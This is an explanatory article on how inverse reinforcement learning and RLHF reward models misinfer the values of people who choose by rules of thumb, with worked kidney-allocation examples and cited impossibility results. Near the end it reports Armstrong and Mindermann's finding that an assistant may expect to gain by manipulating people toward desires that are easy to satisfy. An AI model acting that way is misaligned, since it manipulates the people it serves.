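# How preference learning misreads the values of people who choose by rules of thumb

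## How values are inferred from choices, and what a rule of thumb is

Preference learning uses a person's choices or actions to infer a numerical account of what the person wants. Marketing analysts use it to predict how customers will respond to an offer, and AI companies use it to train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. The inference also requires an assumption about how people's wants lead to their choices, usually that people pick the option that better matches what they want, with some random error.

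Suppose a woman must choose which of two patients gets a donated kidney. One has a child at home, and the other has no dependents but would probably gain more years of life from the transplant. She checks whether each patient has dependents and picks the parent. After she has judged dozens of pairs, a program fits a formula to her answers. The formula gives a large weight to dependents and a weight near zero to years of life, and the program's makers conclude that these weights reflect her values. They may be right, but her answers would be the same if she also cared about years of life and went by dependents alone because one feature is easier to judge than several.

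### Reward functions and inverse reinforcement learning

A reward function assigns each state, action or option a number for how good it is according to the person's values. A policy specifies what someone does in every situation, with probabilities where the behaviour varies. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies the reward function and a program searches by trial and error for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers the reward function from recorded behaviour.

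*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes the data as a log of an expert's decisions. For example, an engineer might have recordings of expert helicopter pilots and want a reward function from which a learning algorithm could reproduce their flying, but nobody observes the pilots' reward directly. Economists have worked on much the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, since the 1980s. They treat a decision-maker's reward as the sum of a part the analyst can model and a random shock that only the decision-maker sees.

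Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, calls economics an inference culture, which tries to recover people's preferences from data, and reinforcement learning a control culture, which takes the objective as given and studies how to act on it. An engineer who takes up inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) moves from control to inference, and so shares the economists' ongoing worry that other accounts of a person may fit the data as well as the true one.

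### Boltzmann rationality and the Bradley-Terry model

If people always chose the option with the highest reward, a single inconsistency would sink the whole inference. Someone who prefers A to B on Monday and B to A on Tuesday fits no reward function at all, unless the two options are exactly tied. So the model has to leave room for error. Boltzmann rationality does this by assuming that a person chooses an option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

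$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta r(a)}}{\sum_{b} e^{\beta r(b)}}$$

Here r(a) is the reward of option a, and the sum runs over every option on offer. Where an action has later consequences, its long-run value takes the place of r(a). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) calls this the default model of random choice in reinforcement learning. With only two options it becomes the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one is a logistic function of the difference in value:

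$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

If a is better than b by 1 and β is 1, the person picks a with probability 1/(1 + 1/e), or about 73%. The probability is 88% when the difference is 2 and 50% when there is no difference.

The parameter β stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the choice is a coin toss whatever the options are worth. At β = 5, a difference of 1 in value gives a 99% chance of picking the better option, and the chance of an error approaches zero as β grows. A negative β would describe someone who reliably picks the worse option. The formula contains only the product of β and the difference in value, so a careful person with mild preferences and a careless person with strong ones can produce identical data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating β therefore requires calibrating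 against a reward function already known from another source. Researchers commonly set β to 1, so the size of the inferred rewards reflects both how reliably the person chooses and how strong their preferences are.

To infer values from choices, the program also needs a form for the reward function. The simplest is an additive model, in which an option's value is a weighted sum of its features, so enough of one feature can make up for a lack of another. In the kidney example, a patient gets a fixed number of points for each dependent and a separate fixed number for each year of life gained. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

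There are reasonable arguments for the Boltzmann formula. If an observer knows only how far a person's choices fall short of the best available option on average, *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) shows that the maximum-entropy distribution, which adds no further assumptions, is the Boltzmann distribution, and that each average shortfall corresponds to exactly one value of β. The formula is also consistent, in that the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. A chooser who takes the best option nine times in ten and otherwise picks at random lacks this consistency. When a new favourite is added, the two old options become equally likely to be chosen, even though one used to win easily.

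However, the formula allows for only one kind of mistake, a random slip that is common when two options are close in value and rare when they are far apart. No setting of β describes a person who never looks at years of life, because that person makes the same mistake, if it is one, however many years are at stake. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) grants that the Boltzmann model is useful but argues that inferring people's values accurately requires richer models of bounded rationality, meaning models of people who choose with limited time, knowledge and computing power.

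### Learning from comparisons of a language model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on a reward learned from people's comparisons of its outputs. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes the standard procedure. Developers first train a language model on examples of the answers they want. They then show pairs of the model's answers to annotators, the people who compare or rate outputs to produce training data. Using these comparisons, they train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model by reinforcement learning so that its answers score highly on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version it had before this step. Here the language model is the policy, since it maps each prompt to probabilities over responses, and the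 reward function assigns a number to each pair of prompt and response.

Developers use the Bradley-Terry model to train the reward model. Some newer methods skip the reward model, but the best known, direct preference optimization, still uses the Bradley-Terry formula to connect comparisons with rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) states the premise that people have a hidden reward function that generates their preferences, or at least that it is reasonable to model them as if they did. Developers also typically use a single fixed β to represent how noisy all the feedback is, so a snap judgement on two long answers counts as much as a considered one.

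### Satisficing

Herbert Simon questioned this picture of choice in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*. He criticized the textbook "economic man", who knows the options, has a stable ranking of outcomes and can calculate which option ranks highest. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity, and proposed that they simplify.

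The most famous simplification is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. Simon's example is a man selling a house who considers $15,000 or more satisfactory and anything less unsatisfactory. Offers may come one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. This was Simon's reply to the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000. The $15,000 is the seller's aspiration level, which can change. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) explain in *Satisficing* that someone who keeps meeting unacceptable options may lower their aspiration level, and that someone choosing a house may have separate levels for price, size and location without adding them up.

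The word has since picked up another meaning. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* uses "satisficing" for the average shortfall from which it derives β, and concludes that satisficing and Boltzmann rationality are equivalent. This is true of the shortfall but not of Simon's seller, whose choices are not scattered at random around the best offer. An observer who knew the seller's aspiration level and the order of the offers could predict every decision.

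### Take-the-best, tallying and threshold rules

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that ignores part of the available information to reach a decision quickly. Gerd Gigerenzer and Wolfgang Gaissmaier's 2011 definition, the usual reference, adds that the aim may be accuracy as well as speed. Three heuristics come up often in research on choices between two options, and a choice between two patients shows how they differ. Patient A has one dependent, would gain twelve years of life and has waited five years. Patient B has three dependents, would gain ten years of life and has waited three years.

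- Take-the-best goes through the features in order of importance and decides on the first one that differs. Someone who puts dependents at the top of the list picks B and never looks at the rest.
- Tallying counts how many features favour each option and ignores their sizes. A wins by two to one, on years gained and years waited.
- A threshold rule reduces a quantity to yes or no. Someone who asks only whether a patient has any dependents finds A and B level on that point, and something else has to decide.

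People do report reasoning like this. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews about kidney allocation in which some participants treated dependents as "none or any" and others tallied.

Take-the-best is the furthest of the three from an additive model, because once one feature decides the choice, no combination of the others can reverse it. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) sets out the rule step by step and points out that variants of it can produce circular choices, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no reward function can reproduce.

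Such rules can be as accurate as methods that use more information. Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people judging which of two German cities has more inhabitants, for all 3,403 pairs of the 83 largest. The simulated people recognised different numbers of cities and knew different shares of nine yes-or-no clues, such as whether a city has a team in the top football league. (Where only one of two cities has such a team, that city is the larger 87% of the time.) Take-the-best, which also ranks a city the person has heard of above one they have not, averaged 65.8% correct. Multiple regression, which weighs every clue and was fitted to the true populations, averaged 65.7%, and plain tallying averaged 65.6%. Take-the-best used fewer than six pieces of information per question on average, out of a possible twenty. A version that went through the clues in random order was only about one percentage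 point less accurate.

The guesses in the contest could be checked against the cities' actual sizes, but no record lists which patient ought to get the kidney. The contest therefore cannot show that a rule of thumb serves a person's values as well as it served these guesses. It does weaken the idea that anyone who ignores information must be choosing badly.

How well a shortcut works also depends on the situation. Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing usually falls short of careful optimisation when a person knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities. Satisficing can do better than more complex methods when nobody can work out the best option because the possibilities are too many or impossible to foresee. Chess, for example, has too many possibilities. Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game position allow about 10<sup>24</sup> sequences,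 but found that he could manage by examining fewer than a hundred if he searched only for clearly winning positions.

### Predicting a choice and explaining it

A model may predict choices well and still be wrong about why people made them. When Simon wrote, economists were debating whether that matters. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic, so long as its predictions are accurate enough for their purpose. Simon wanted a model of how people actually decide. Predictive accuracy is often not enough to identify how they do. In one of the kidney studies that Cousins and colleagues analysed, an additive model and a model that allowed for threshold rules both predicted 90% of people's choices on average.

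Friedman's standard is good enough for some purposes. A shop that wants to know how many customers will use a coupon has little need to know how those customers decide. Preference learning usually needs a stricter standard, because people use the inferred reward function as a statement of what someone wants and act on it in cases that person never judged.

Suppose that in every pair the woman saw, one patient had no dependents and the other had exactly one. An additive model with a large weight per dependent fits her answers, and so does a rule that favors a patient with any dependents over a patient with none. A hospital then uses the additive model to choose between a parent of one and a parent of four. The model puts the parent of four ahead by three times that weight, but under her rule the two are tied. The hospital could find this error by asking her about such a pair. More choices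 would not so easily show whether she goes by dependents because nothing else matters to her or because it is quick.

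## How a rule of thumb is read as a motive

A survey small enough to work through by hand shows how a rule of thumb turns into a set of weights. Each question describes two patients who need the same kidney. Each patient either has dependents or has none, and would gain a whole number of years of life from the transplant. The two patients always differ in at least one of these respects, and their years gained never differ by more than ten. One respondent applies take-the-best without error and checks dependents first, so the years gained decide the choice only when both patients have dependents or neither does.

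### Where the exchange rate comes from

An additive model gives a patient D points for having dependents and Y points for each year gained. It reproduces all of the respondent's answers if Y is above zero and D is more than 10Y. The first condition makes the model choose the patient who would gain more years when both or neither have dependents. The second makes it choose a patient with dependents over one without who would gain ten more years. Weights of D = 11 and Y = 1 meet both conditions, and so do D = 500 and Y = 1. These weights express very different values, since dependents count for as much as 11 years of life under the first pair and 500 under the second.

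The answers do not distinguish between the two, so the fitting procedure determines which is chosen. With weights of 11 and 1, the options in the closest cases, such as dependents against ten extra years, differ by only 1 point, so the Bradley-Terry model gives the respondent's actual answer a probability of 73%. Multiplying both weights by ten raises it above 99.99%. The respondent never breaks the rule, so the data are what statisticians call separable. Scaling up the weights always makes the recorded answers more probable, and no finite weights fit best.

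In practice the program has to stop somewhere. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved what happens under gradient descent, a common method that improves the fit in small steps. The weights grow without limit, but the ratio between them settles at the maximum-margin solution. This is the smallest set of weights, measured by the sum of their squares, that puts every chosen option ahead by at least 1 point:

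$$\min_{D,\,Y}\; D^2 + Y^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Y \ge 1 \;\text{ and }\; D - 10Y \ge 1$$

The smallest allowed Y is 1, so the smallest D is 11. The ratio approaches 11 to 1 very slowly, and some other fitting methods can converge to different ratios.

If the survey had included gaps of up to 20 years, the second condition would have been D − 20Y ≥ 1 and the ratio would have been 21 to 1. In this kind of survey the ratio always equals the largest gap in years plus the smallest, here 10 plus 1. If the gaps had still gone up to 10 years but in half-year steps, the ratio would have been 10.5 to 1. Whoever wrote the questions chose the largest and smallest gaps, and the respondent's rule contains no exchange rate between dependents and years.

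Occasional slips make the best-fitting weights finite, but the questionnaire still determines the exchange rate. If the respondent slips equally often on every question, doubling every gap in years in the survey would leave the pattern of answers unchanged, because this person notices only which patient would gain more years, not how many more. The formula would then fit equally well with Y halved, and dependents would seem to be worth twice as many years.

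Using these weights to make decisions can produce choices the respondent would reject. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a patient with dependents and a patient without dependents who would gain 15 more years. The 11-to-1 model scores the second patient 4 points higher, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 98% chance that the respondent would choose that patient. The respondent would pick the first patient every time. If the survey had gone up to 20 years, a model fitted to it would have scored the first patient higher too.

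The pattern repeats with more features. Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009), in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*, note that an additive model can reproduce a rule like take-the-best over yes-or-no features if each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones. Weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16 would work for five features. These weights seem to show that the person cares sixteen times as much about the top feature as about the bottom one, but the person has only ranked the features.

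### Rules and steep trade-offs

Transport economists face the same problem when they estimate what travellers would pay to save time. Hess, Rose and Polak (2010), in *Non-trading, lexicographic and inconsistent behaviour in stated choice data*, consider choices between a cheap trip and a fast one. Each choice puts a limit on the traveller's value of time. Someone who pays €10 to save an hour values the hour at €10 or more, and someone who refuses values it at less. A traveller who always takes the cheap trip gives only an upper limit, the lowest price per hour in the survey, and one who always takes the fast trip gives only a lower limit. Similarly, the kidney respondent's answers support only "more than ten years".

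These travellers might not be using a rule. Someone who would trade dependents against years only at 30 years or more would give the same answers in a survey that stops at ten. Killi, Nossum and Veisten (2007), in *Lexicographic answering in travel choice*, argue that this is the main explanation in three Norwegian travel surveys, where most times and prices stayed within about 25% of the person's usual trip. A large majority of the people who always decided on one feature had rated the difference between its highest and lowest values as "very important". People who always decided on one feature were also more likely than others to say afterwards that it had decided their choices.

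That is fair evidence that many of them cared a great deal about the feature, but weaker evidence that they were weighing it against the others, because someone who goes by a single feature would naturally choose an important one. Killi and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out simplification, and that people may have been justifying their choices after the fact. For the kidney survey, the two explanations lead to different decisions once the gap passes 30 years, but neither supports the figure of 11.

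### A skipped feature looks like indifference

The shortcut in the worked example makes the model misjudge the size of a motive, but other shortcuts can hide a motive completely. The woman who judged kidney patients only by their dependents may also have cared about years of life, even though the model gave years of life a weight near zero.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a person who teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table by guiding it through the movement. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the cup passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot later keeps the cup upright but carries it too close to the laptop. Merker and colleagues trace the problem to the single β in the Boltzmann formula and replace it with one for each feature:

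$$P(\text{path}) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\text{path})\Big)$$

Here φ<sub>i</sub> is the amount of feature i along the path, θ<sub>i</sub> is how much the person cares about it, and β<sub>i</sub> is how closely the person attends to it. If β<sub>i</sub> is zero, every value of θ<sub>i</sub> gives the same probabilities, so the demonstrations contain no information about whether the person cares. A method that assumes equal attention to everything will still estimate that θ<sub>i</sub> is near zero.

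One proposed remedy is to find features that vary a lot between demonstrations and ask the person about them. Features that nobody cares about also vary a lot, so a language model first removes those that a typical person would consider irrelevant. The model's filtering and the person's answers both add information that the demonstrations lack.

Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. The researchers told them all four goals of the task and reminded them before each round. Further demonstrations improved the learned reward only when the robot named the feature it was unsure about. The improvement was 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the gap between the best and worst paths. With no guidance, the learned reward became worse by 0.018. The effects are small and so is the group, but the results suggest that people can know a feature matters and still fail to show it in their demonstrations.

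*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, applies the idea to comparisons. The program discards what the demonstrations implied about the skipped features and asks the person to choose between pairs of paths that differ on them. In simulations this beat the standard method by 13% on average after five questions. In a study with another twelve participants, telling people which feature to look at also helped. But in some of the simulations the gains from directing attention faded as the questions went on, because directing people to one feature again produced answers that gave no information about how to balance it against the others. One participant was not "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others.

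### A threshold looks like satiation

Suppose a survey describes patients with between zero and four dependents, and one respondent considers only whether a patient has any. An analyst who suspects that the first dependent matters most could fit a separate weight for each additional dependent. The first would get a large weight, and the second, third and fourth would get zero. This looks like what economists call satiation, where more of a good thing adds nothing, as if the respondent did not care whether an operation saves the parent of one child or of four. But the respondent may care a good deal, and use the yes-or-no question because it is quick.

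A threshold can also hide a motive altogether if every value in the survey falls on one side of it. Hess and colleagues give the example of a driver who ignores road tolls throughout a survey because none of them reaches some psychological threshold. The fitted model would predict that this driver would pay any toll, however large, although the survey tested only small ones.

### An option never considered looks like one rejected

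People overlook whole options as well as features. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes someone who looks only at the first page of search results and picks the best item there. The item they would like most may be on the second page, but an observer who assumes they saw every result will conclude that they prefer the one they picked.

If people might overlook anything, then any choice is compatible with any preference. Masatlioglu and colleagues can still infer some preferences by assuming that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change which options they do notice. Suppose someone picks x, but switches to something else when y is taken off the list. Under this assumption, they must have noticed y and picked x over it, so they prefer x to y. Standard theory treats the same switch as irrational. *Random Utility and Limited Consideration* (2018)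 reports that the classical model of random choice, of which the Boltzmann formula is one version, does not identify preferences when people consider only some of their options.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, examined how much harm results when a robot is wrong about which options a person considered. In their example, a shopper notices a packet of peanuts because of its flashy wrapping and buys it, without seeing a cheaper packet that contains more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer a preference for flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

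Freedman and colleagues simulated people moving across four boards of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares and a goal in one corner. Each simulated person had a reward function that depended on lava, the goal and time taken, and demonstrated the best path from a limited set. A robot then inferred the reward function twice, once assuming the person's real set of options and once assuming a wrong set. The researchers measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earns, by the person's own reward function, when it acts on the second inference instead of the first. They ran 24 cases for each of five kinds of error.

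| Options the robot assumes, compared with the person's real ones | Who has the best option | Mean regret | Usual effect on the robot's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some missing | Both | 0.04 | Too high |
| Some extra | Both | −0.04 | Too low |
| Some missing and some extra | Both | −0.001 | Too high |
| Some extra | Robot's set only | 0.228 | Too low |
| Some missing and some extra | Robot's set only | 2.059 | No clear pattern |

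The median regret was zero for all five kinds of error, so a wrong set of options often made no difference to what the robot did. The averages for the first two cancel out because swapping the two sets turns one into the other. Freedman and colleagues proved more generally that the expected regret is exactly zero if the person would pick the same option from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse.

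The last row is much worse, with regret as high as 24.7 in one case. A person who has only bad options picks the least bad. If the robot's set contains nothing worse, that pick looks like the worst choice available, and the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants. In one example, the person chose the one of two poor paths with slightly less lava. That path was the longest in the robot's set and had the most lava, so the robot inferred that the person liked long paths and lava.

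Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large set of options, which makes the last kind of error less likely. However, this replaces rare disasters with smaller, more common mistakes. For example, assuming that the shopper saw every packet on the shelf led to the false conclusion that the shopper liked flashy wrapping, an error of the fourth kind.

The sets in these experiments were also random, whereas people's blind spots follow patterns. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal, as people might if they take "goal" to mean the place to finish. The robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The regret was 0.666, higher than every average in the table except the last.

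### A consistent mistake looks like a strong preference

The Boltzmann formula models all mistakes as random, so a mistake that someone makes consistently looks like a preference, and the more consistent the mistake, the stronger the preference seems. If a person picks the worse of two options 19 times out of 20, the best fit (with β set to 1) scores that option higher by the natural logarithm of 19, or about 2.9 points. If they pick it 99 times out of 100, the gap rises to about 4.6 points.

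Steinhardt and Evans collected several examples in their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Someone who keeps forgetting their passwords has to keep resetting them, and a program that records their keystrokes might infer that they want to reset them. Someone who walks to a café without knowing it has closed appears to have wanted a walk.

In one worked example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Doing the task reduces her reward by 1 unit on any day, and finishing early is slightly better than finishing late. A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, but Alice puts it off until the last day, as people often do with tasks they care about.

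Steinhardt and Evans fitted Alice's behaviour with a standard model, which assumes that people choose the best action with some random error. After she had put the task off for six days, the model gave a high probability that it was worth less to her than the work it took. When she finally did it, the estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because the model could fit the whole sequence only by treating her choices as mostly noise. They also fitted a model that allowed for hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate costs and rewards. That model never gave a high probability that Alice did not care about the task.

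### Why good predictions do not protect the inferred values

A model can attribute a false motive to people and still predict their choices correctly. In the kidney example, the 11-to-1 model would get every new answer right, provided that the new questions came from the same survey. Researchers therefore cannot always catch a false motive by testing a model on choices it has not seen.

Experiments with real choices also support this. In *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, Johnson and Meyer (1984) studied how people choose apartments and fitted an additive model to the results. People used the information differently depending on how many apartments they had to choose from, and the fitted weights changed too. Johnson and Meyer had expected the model to predict less accurately when it misrepresented how people were choosing, but the data did not support this. Anyone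 who interpreted the weights as values would have concluded that people want different things from an apartment when the list is longer.

Dieckmann and colleagues compared additive models with models that decide on one feature at a time, using 142 participants' ratings and rankings of skiing jackets. The additive model was better overall at predicting answers held back from the fitting, but the one-feature-at-a-time model did better for a considerable minority of participants. They point out that most analysts who use additive models aim only to predict the outcome, which is the standard Friedman defended.

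Steinhardt and Evans explain why predictive accuracy is a weak safeguard against inferring the wrong motive. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict every day correctly, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal might lower its accuracy below 99%. A researcher who chooses the more accurate model would then choose the one with the false motive.

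One objection is that real behaviour is richer than this. The way a student studies, for instance, might show that an exam is coming, and a model that includes the exam would then predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans accept this but do not think researchers can count on it, since structure that matters only in unusual cases adds little to a model's average score. They note that language models which treated a sentence as a simple chain of words had outperformed models built on grammatical structure, although linguists had good reason to think that the structure was real.

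### New situations

Inferring the wrong motive causes problems when circumstances change. If a shortcut to the goal becomes available, the person who spent 99 days on boring work will take it. A model in which they enjoy the work predicts they will carry on, and an assistant built on that model might keep finding them more of it.

The kidney model fails in the same way, and its errors can be counted. When only one patient has dependents, the survey allows 21 gaps in years gained, from ten in that patient's favour to ten against, and the model's predictions match the respondent's choices at all of them. In a hospital where the gap can reach 20 years in either direction, there are 41 possible gaps. The model predicts the wrong choice at the nine where the other patient would gain 12 to 20 more years, and it predicts no preference where that patient would gain 11 more.

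How much harm a false motive does therefore depends on how far the new cases differ from the old ones. In the coffee-cup simulations, Merker and colleagues found that little went wrong at first when the demonstrator ignored the cup's height above the table. Paths that did well on the other three features could happen to do well on height too. In a room where height did not vary with the other features, the same gap in the learned reward would lead to paths that did poorly on height.

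Steinhardt and Evans doubt that testing the model in a wide range of situations would solve the problem. They give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks or believes he would only start again. A model in which Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour correctly in almost any situation researchers could devise. People who know something about addiction would still hesitate to say that he values it, and would not want an assistant to offer him cigarettes. Their reasons come from what they know about addiction and about people, which more observations of Bob would not supply. An impossibility theorem makes this limit precise.

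## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from rules

Suppose an observer knew what the woman in the kidney example would choose in every possible case. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the observer still could not work out what she values. Her choices depend both on what she wants and on how she turns those wants into choices, and many combinations of the two produce the same behaviour.

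### A planner for every reward function

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function R, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner p. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all the person's skill, biases and rules of thumb, and it also specifies what the person would do if they wanted something else. The observer sees only the resulting policy π, and a pair is compatible with that policy if p(R) = π.

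The observer is assumed to know the person's whole policy and how the environment works, so a shortage of data is not the problem. Watching the person for longer would add nothing, because the observer can already predict every action.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that maps every reward function to π.

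Behaviour therefore rules out no reward function at all. Suppose the woman always picks the patient with dependents when only one of the two has any. Each of these explanations fits:

| What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Dependents only | She picks the patient who is better by her values |
| Dependents and years of life | She goes by dependents because that is quick |
| Years of life only | She wrongly takes dependents as a sign that a patient will live longer |
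| Patients without dependents | She always picks the patient she values less |

Only the last row sounds absurd, and that is because of what we already believe about people, not because of anything in her choices.

Working with probabilities does not avoid the problem. The probability of a policy given a reward function is an average over planners:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

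Here P(p) is how likely the observer considers each planner before seeing any choices, and without it the left-hand side is undefined. Assuming Boltzmann rationality with a fixed β puts all of this probability on one planner. Armstrong and Mindermann see the theorem as an instance of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### The rule as its own reward

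Some compatible pairs fit the policy perfectly while explaining nothing about it. Armstrong and Mindermann call these degenerate, and build three of them:

- **An indifferent planner with zero reward.** The planner returns π whatever the reward function is, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this account the woman wants nothing and follows her rule anyway.
- **A greedy planner with a reward for following the policy.** The planner takes whichever action has the highest immediate reward. The reward function, written R<sub>π</sub>, gives 1 to the action that π takes in each state and 0 to every other action.
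- **An anti-greedy planner with that reward negated.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever π does. On this account the woman longs to break her rule and fails every time.

The greedy pair is the clearest case of misreading a rule of thumb, because it treats the rule itself as the value. Under this pair, the woman scores a point for picking the patient with dependents and doesn't care what happens to either patient. An assistant that maximised R<sub>π</sub> would apply her rule everywhere, even where she used it only because she was in a hurry.

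*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that, under the Boltzmann model, the logarithm of a person's choice probabilities is always a reward function that reproduces those probabilities. Whatever the person does most often gets the highest reward, so a consistent mistake again looks like a strong preference.

A good fit to a person's behaviour is no evidence that the model is right about how the person chooses. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that maximum-entropy IRL, a close relative of the Boltzmann model, can fit a reward function to any policy that gives every action some chance of being chosen. If the person does not choose in the assumed way, that reward function may not be their own. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025),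 for instance, fitted IRL to simulated drivers with limited attention by letting it add a bonus for driving over patches of ice.

### How much a wrong guess can cost

An assistant might hope to find a policy that works tolerably well whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out with a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Write Reg(σ, R) for the regret of the assistant's policy σ, meaning how far its expected reward under R falls below the best possible. Then for every σ:

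$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\max_{\sigma',\,R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\sigma', R)$$

For any policy the assistant picks, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake, because every reward function has an opposite. Suppose the widest gap between the best and worst policies under any reward function is 100 points. Under that reward function, a policy 60 points above the worst has a regret of 40, meaning it falls 40 points short of the best. Under the opposite reward function, the worst policy becomes the best, and the same policy has a regret of 60. The most cautious choice is a policy in the middle, which loses 50 points under either one.

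This worst case shows that observation alone cannot support a better guarantee. It covers all reward functions, however strange, so it does not predict how an actual assistant would perform.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a similar bound for a program that must act for someone using an archive about them. Suppose two possible worlds produce the same archive, but the person prefers a different action in each. The program's chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most 1, so in one of them it errs at least half the time, and a longer archive of the same kind does not help.

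According to the same source, direct and reliable statements of preference could distinguish the worlds. That is true, but behaviour alone cannot show that a statement is reliable, because a policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers everything a person does, including what they say. If the woman says that she also cares about years of life, the indifferent planner fits her remark as easily as it fits her choices. The remark becomes evidence about her values once the observer assumes that she is sincere and knows what she values.

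The problem gets worse when the assistant can change how people behave. If an advertisement manipulates people into buying something, their behaviour could mean that they want the product and are acting rationally, or that the advertisement overrode what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant giving even a small probability to the first explanation may expect to gain by pushing people towards desires that are easy to satisfy.

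### Why simplicity does not settle it

Results like this are common in machine learning, where they are called "no free lunch" theorems. The usual way around them is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest explanation that fits the data. The reward for following the policy looks contrived, so one might expect Occam's razor to rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Their argument that the degenerate pairs are simple has three steps:

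1. Take the shortest program that outputs any compatible pair (p, R).
2. Add an instruction to run p on R. The output is now the policy π.
3. Add an instruction to wrap π up as a degenerate pair, for example as a planner that ignores its input and returns π, together with a reward of zero.

The new program is longer than the shortest one only by the added instructions, which are brief in most programming languages. A greedy planner, for example, takes little more than a loop over the actions and a comparison. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if such operations never add more than c to the program's length. In such a language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c longer than the shortest possible explanation.

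They prove a second result by negating both the planner and the reward. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. The pair (−p, −R) then produces the same policy as (p, R), and their programs differ in length by at most c. So even if simplicity did lead to a sensible account of someone's values, an account with the opposite values would be almost equally simple.

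Opposite values can explain the same behaviour even when both planners are sensible, not just when one gets everything backwards. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Bob can beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and judge from the odds that she will win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he will. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites.

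Seeing which information Alice used might show which version of her we are watching, and Armstrong and Mindermann write out a short program for each version. This works only if the observer knows which parts of the program represent the cards and which represent Bob's manner, and nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. Armstrong and Mindermann grant that in practice we could tell by watching Alice when she knew Bob's cards, but we would then be relying on a great many assumptions about people.

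The proofs depend on the language used to measure complexity. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the sensible pair, making that pair the simplest explanation. Switching languages changes every complexity by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large, and defining a reasonable language is an old open problem. This is a real gap in the formal result, but it doesn't much help anyone who hopes to learn values from behaviour, because whoever designed that language would already have to know the sensible pair.

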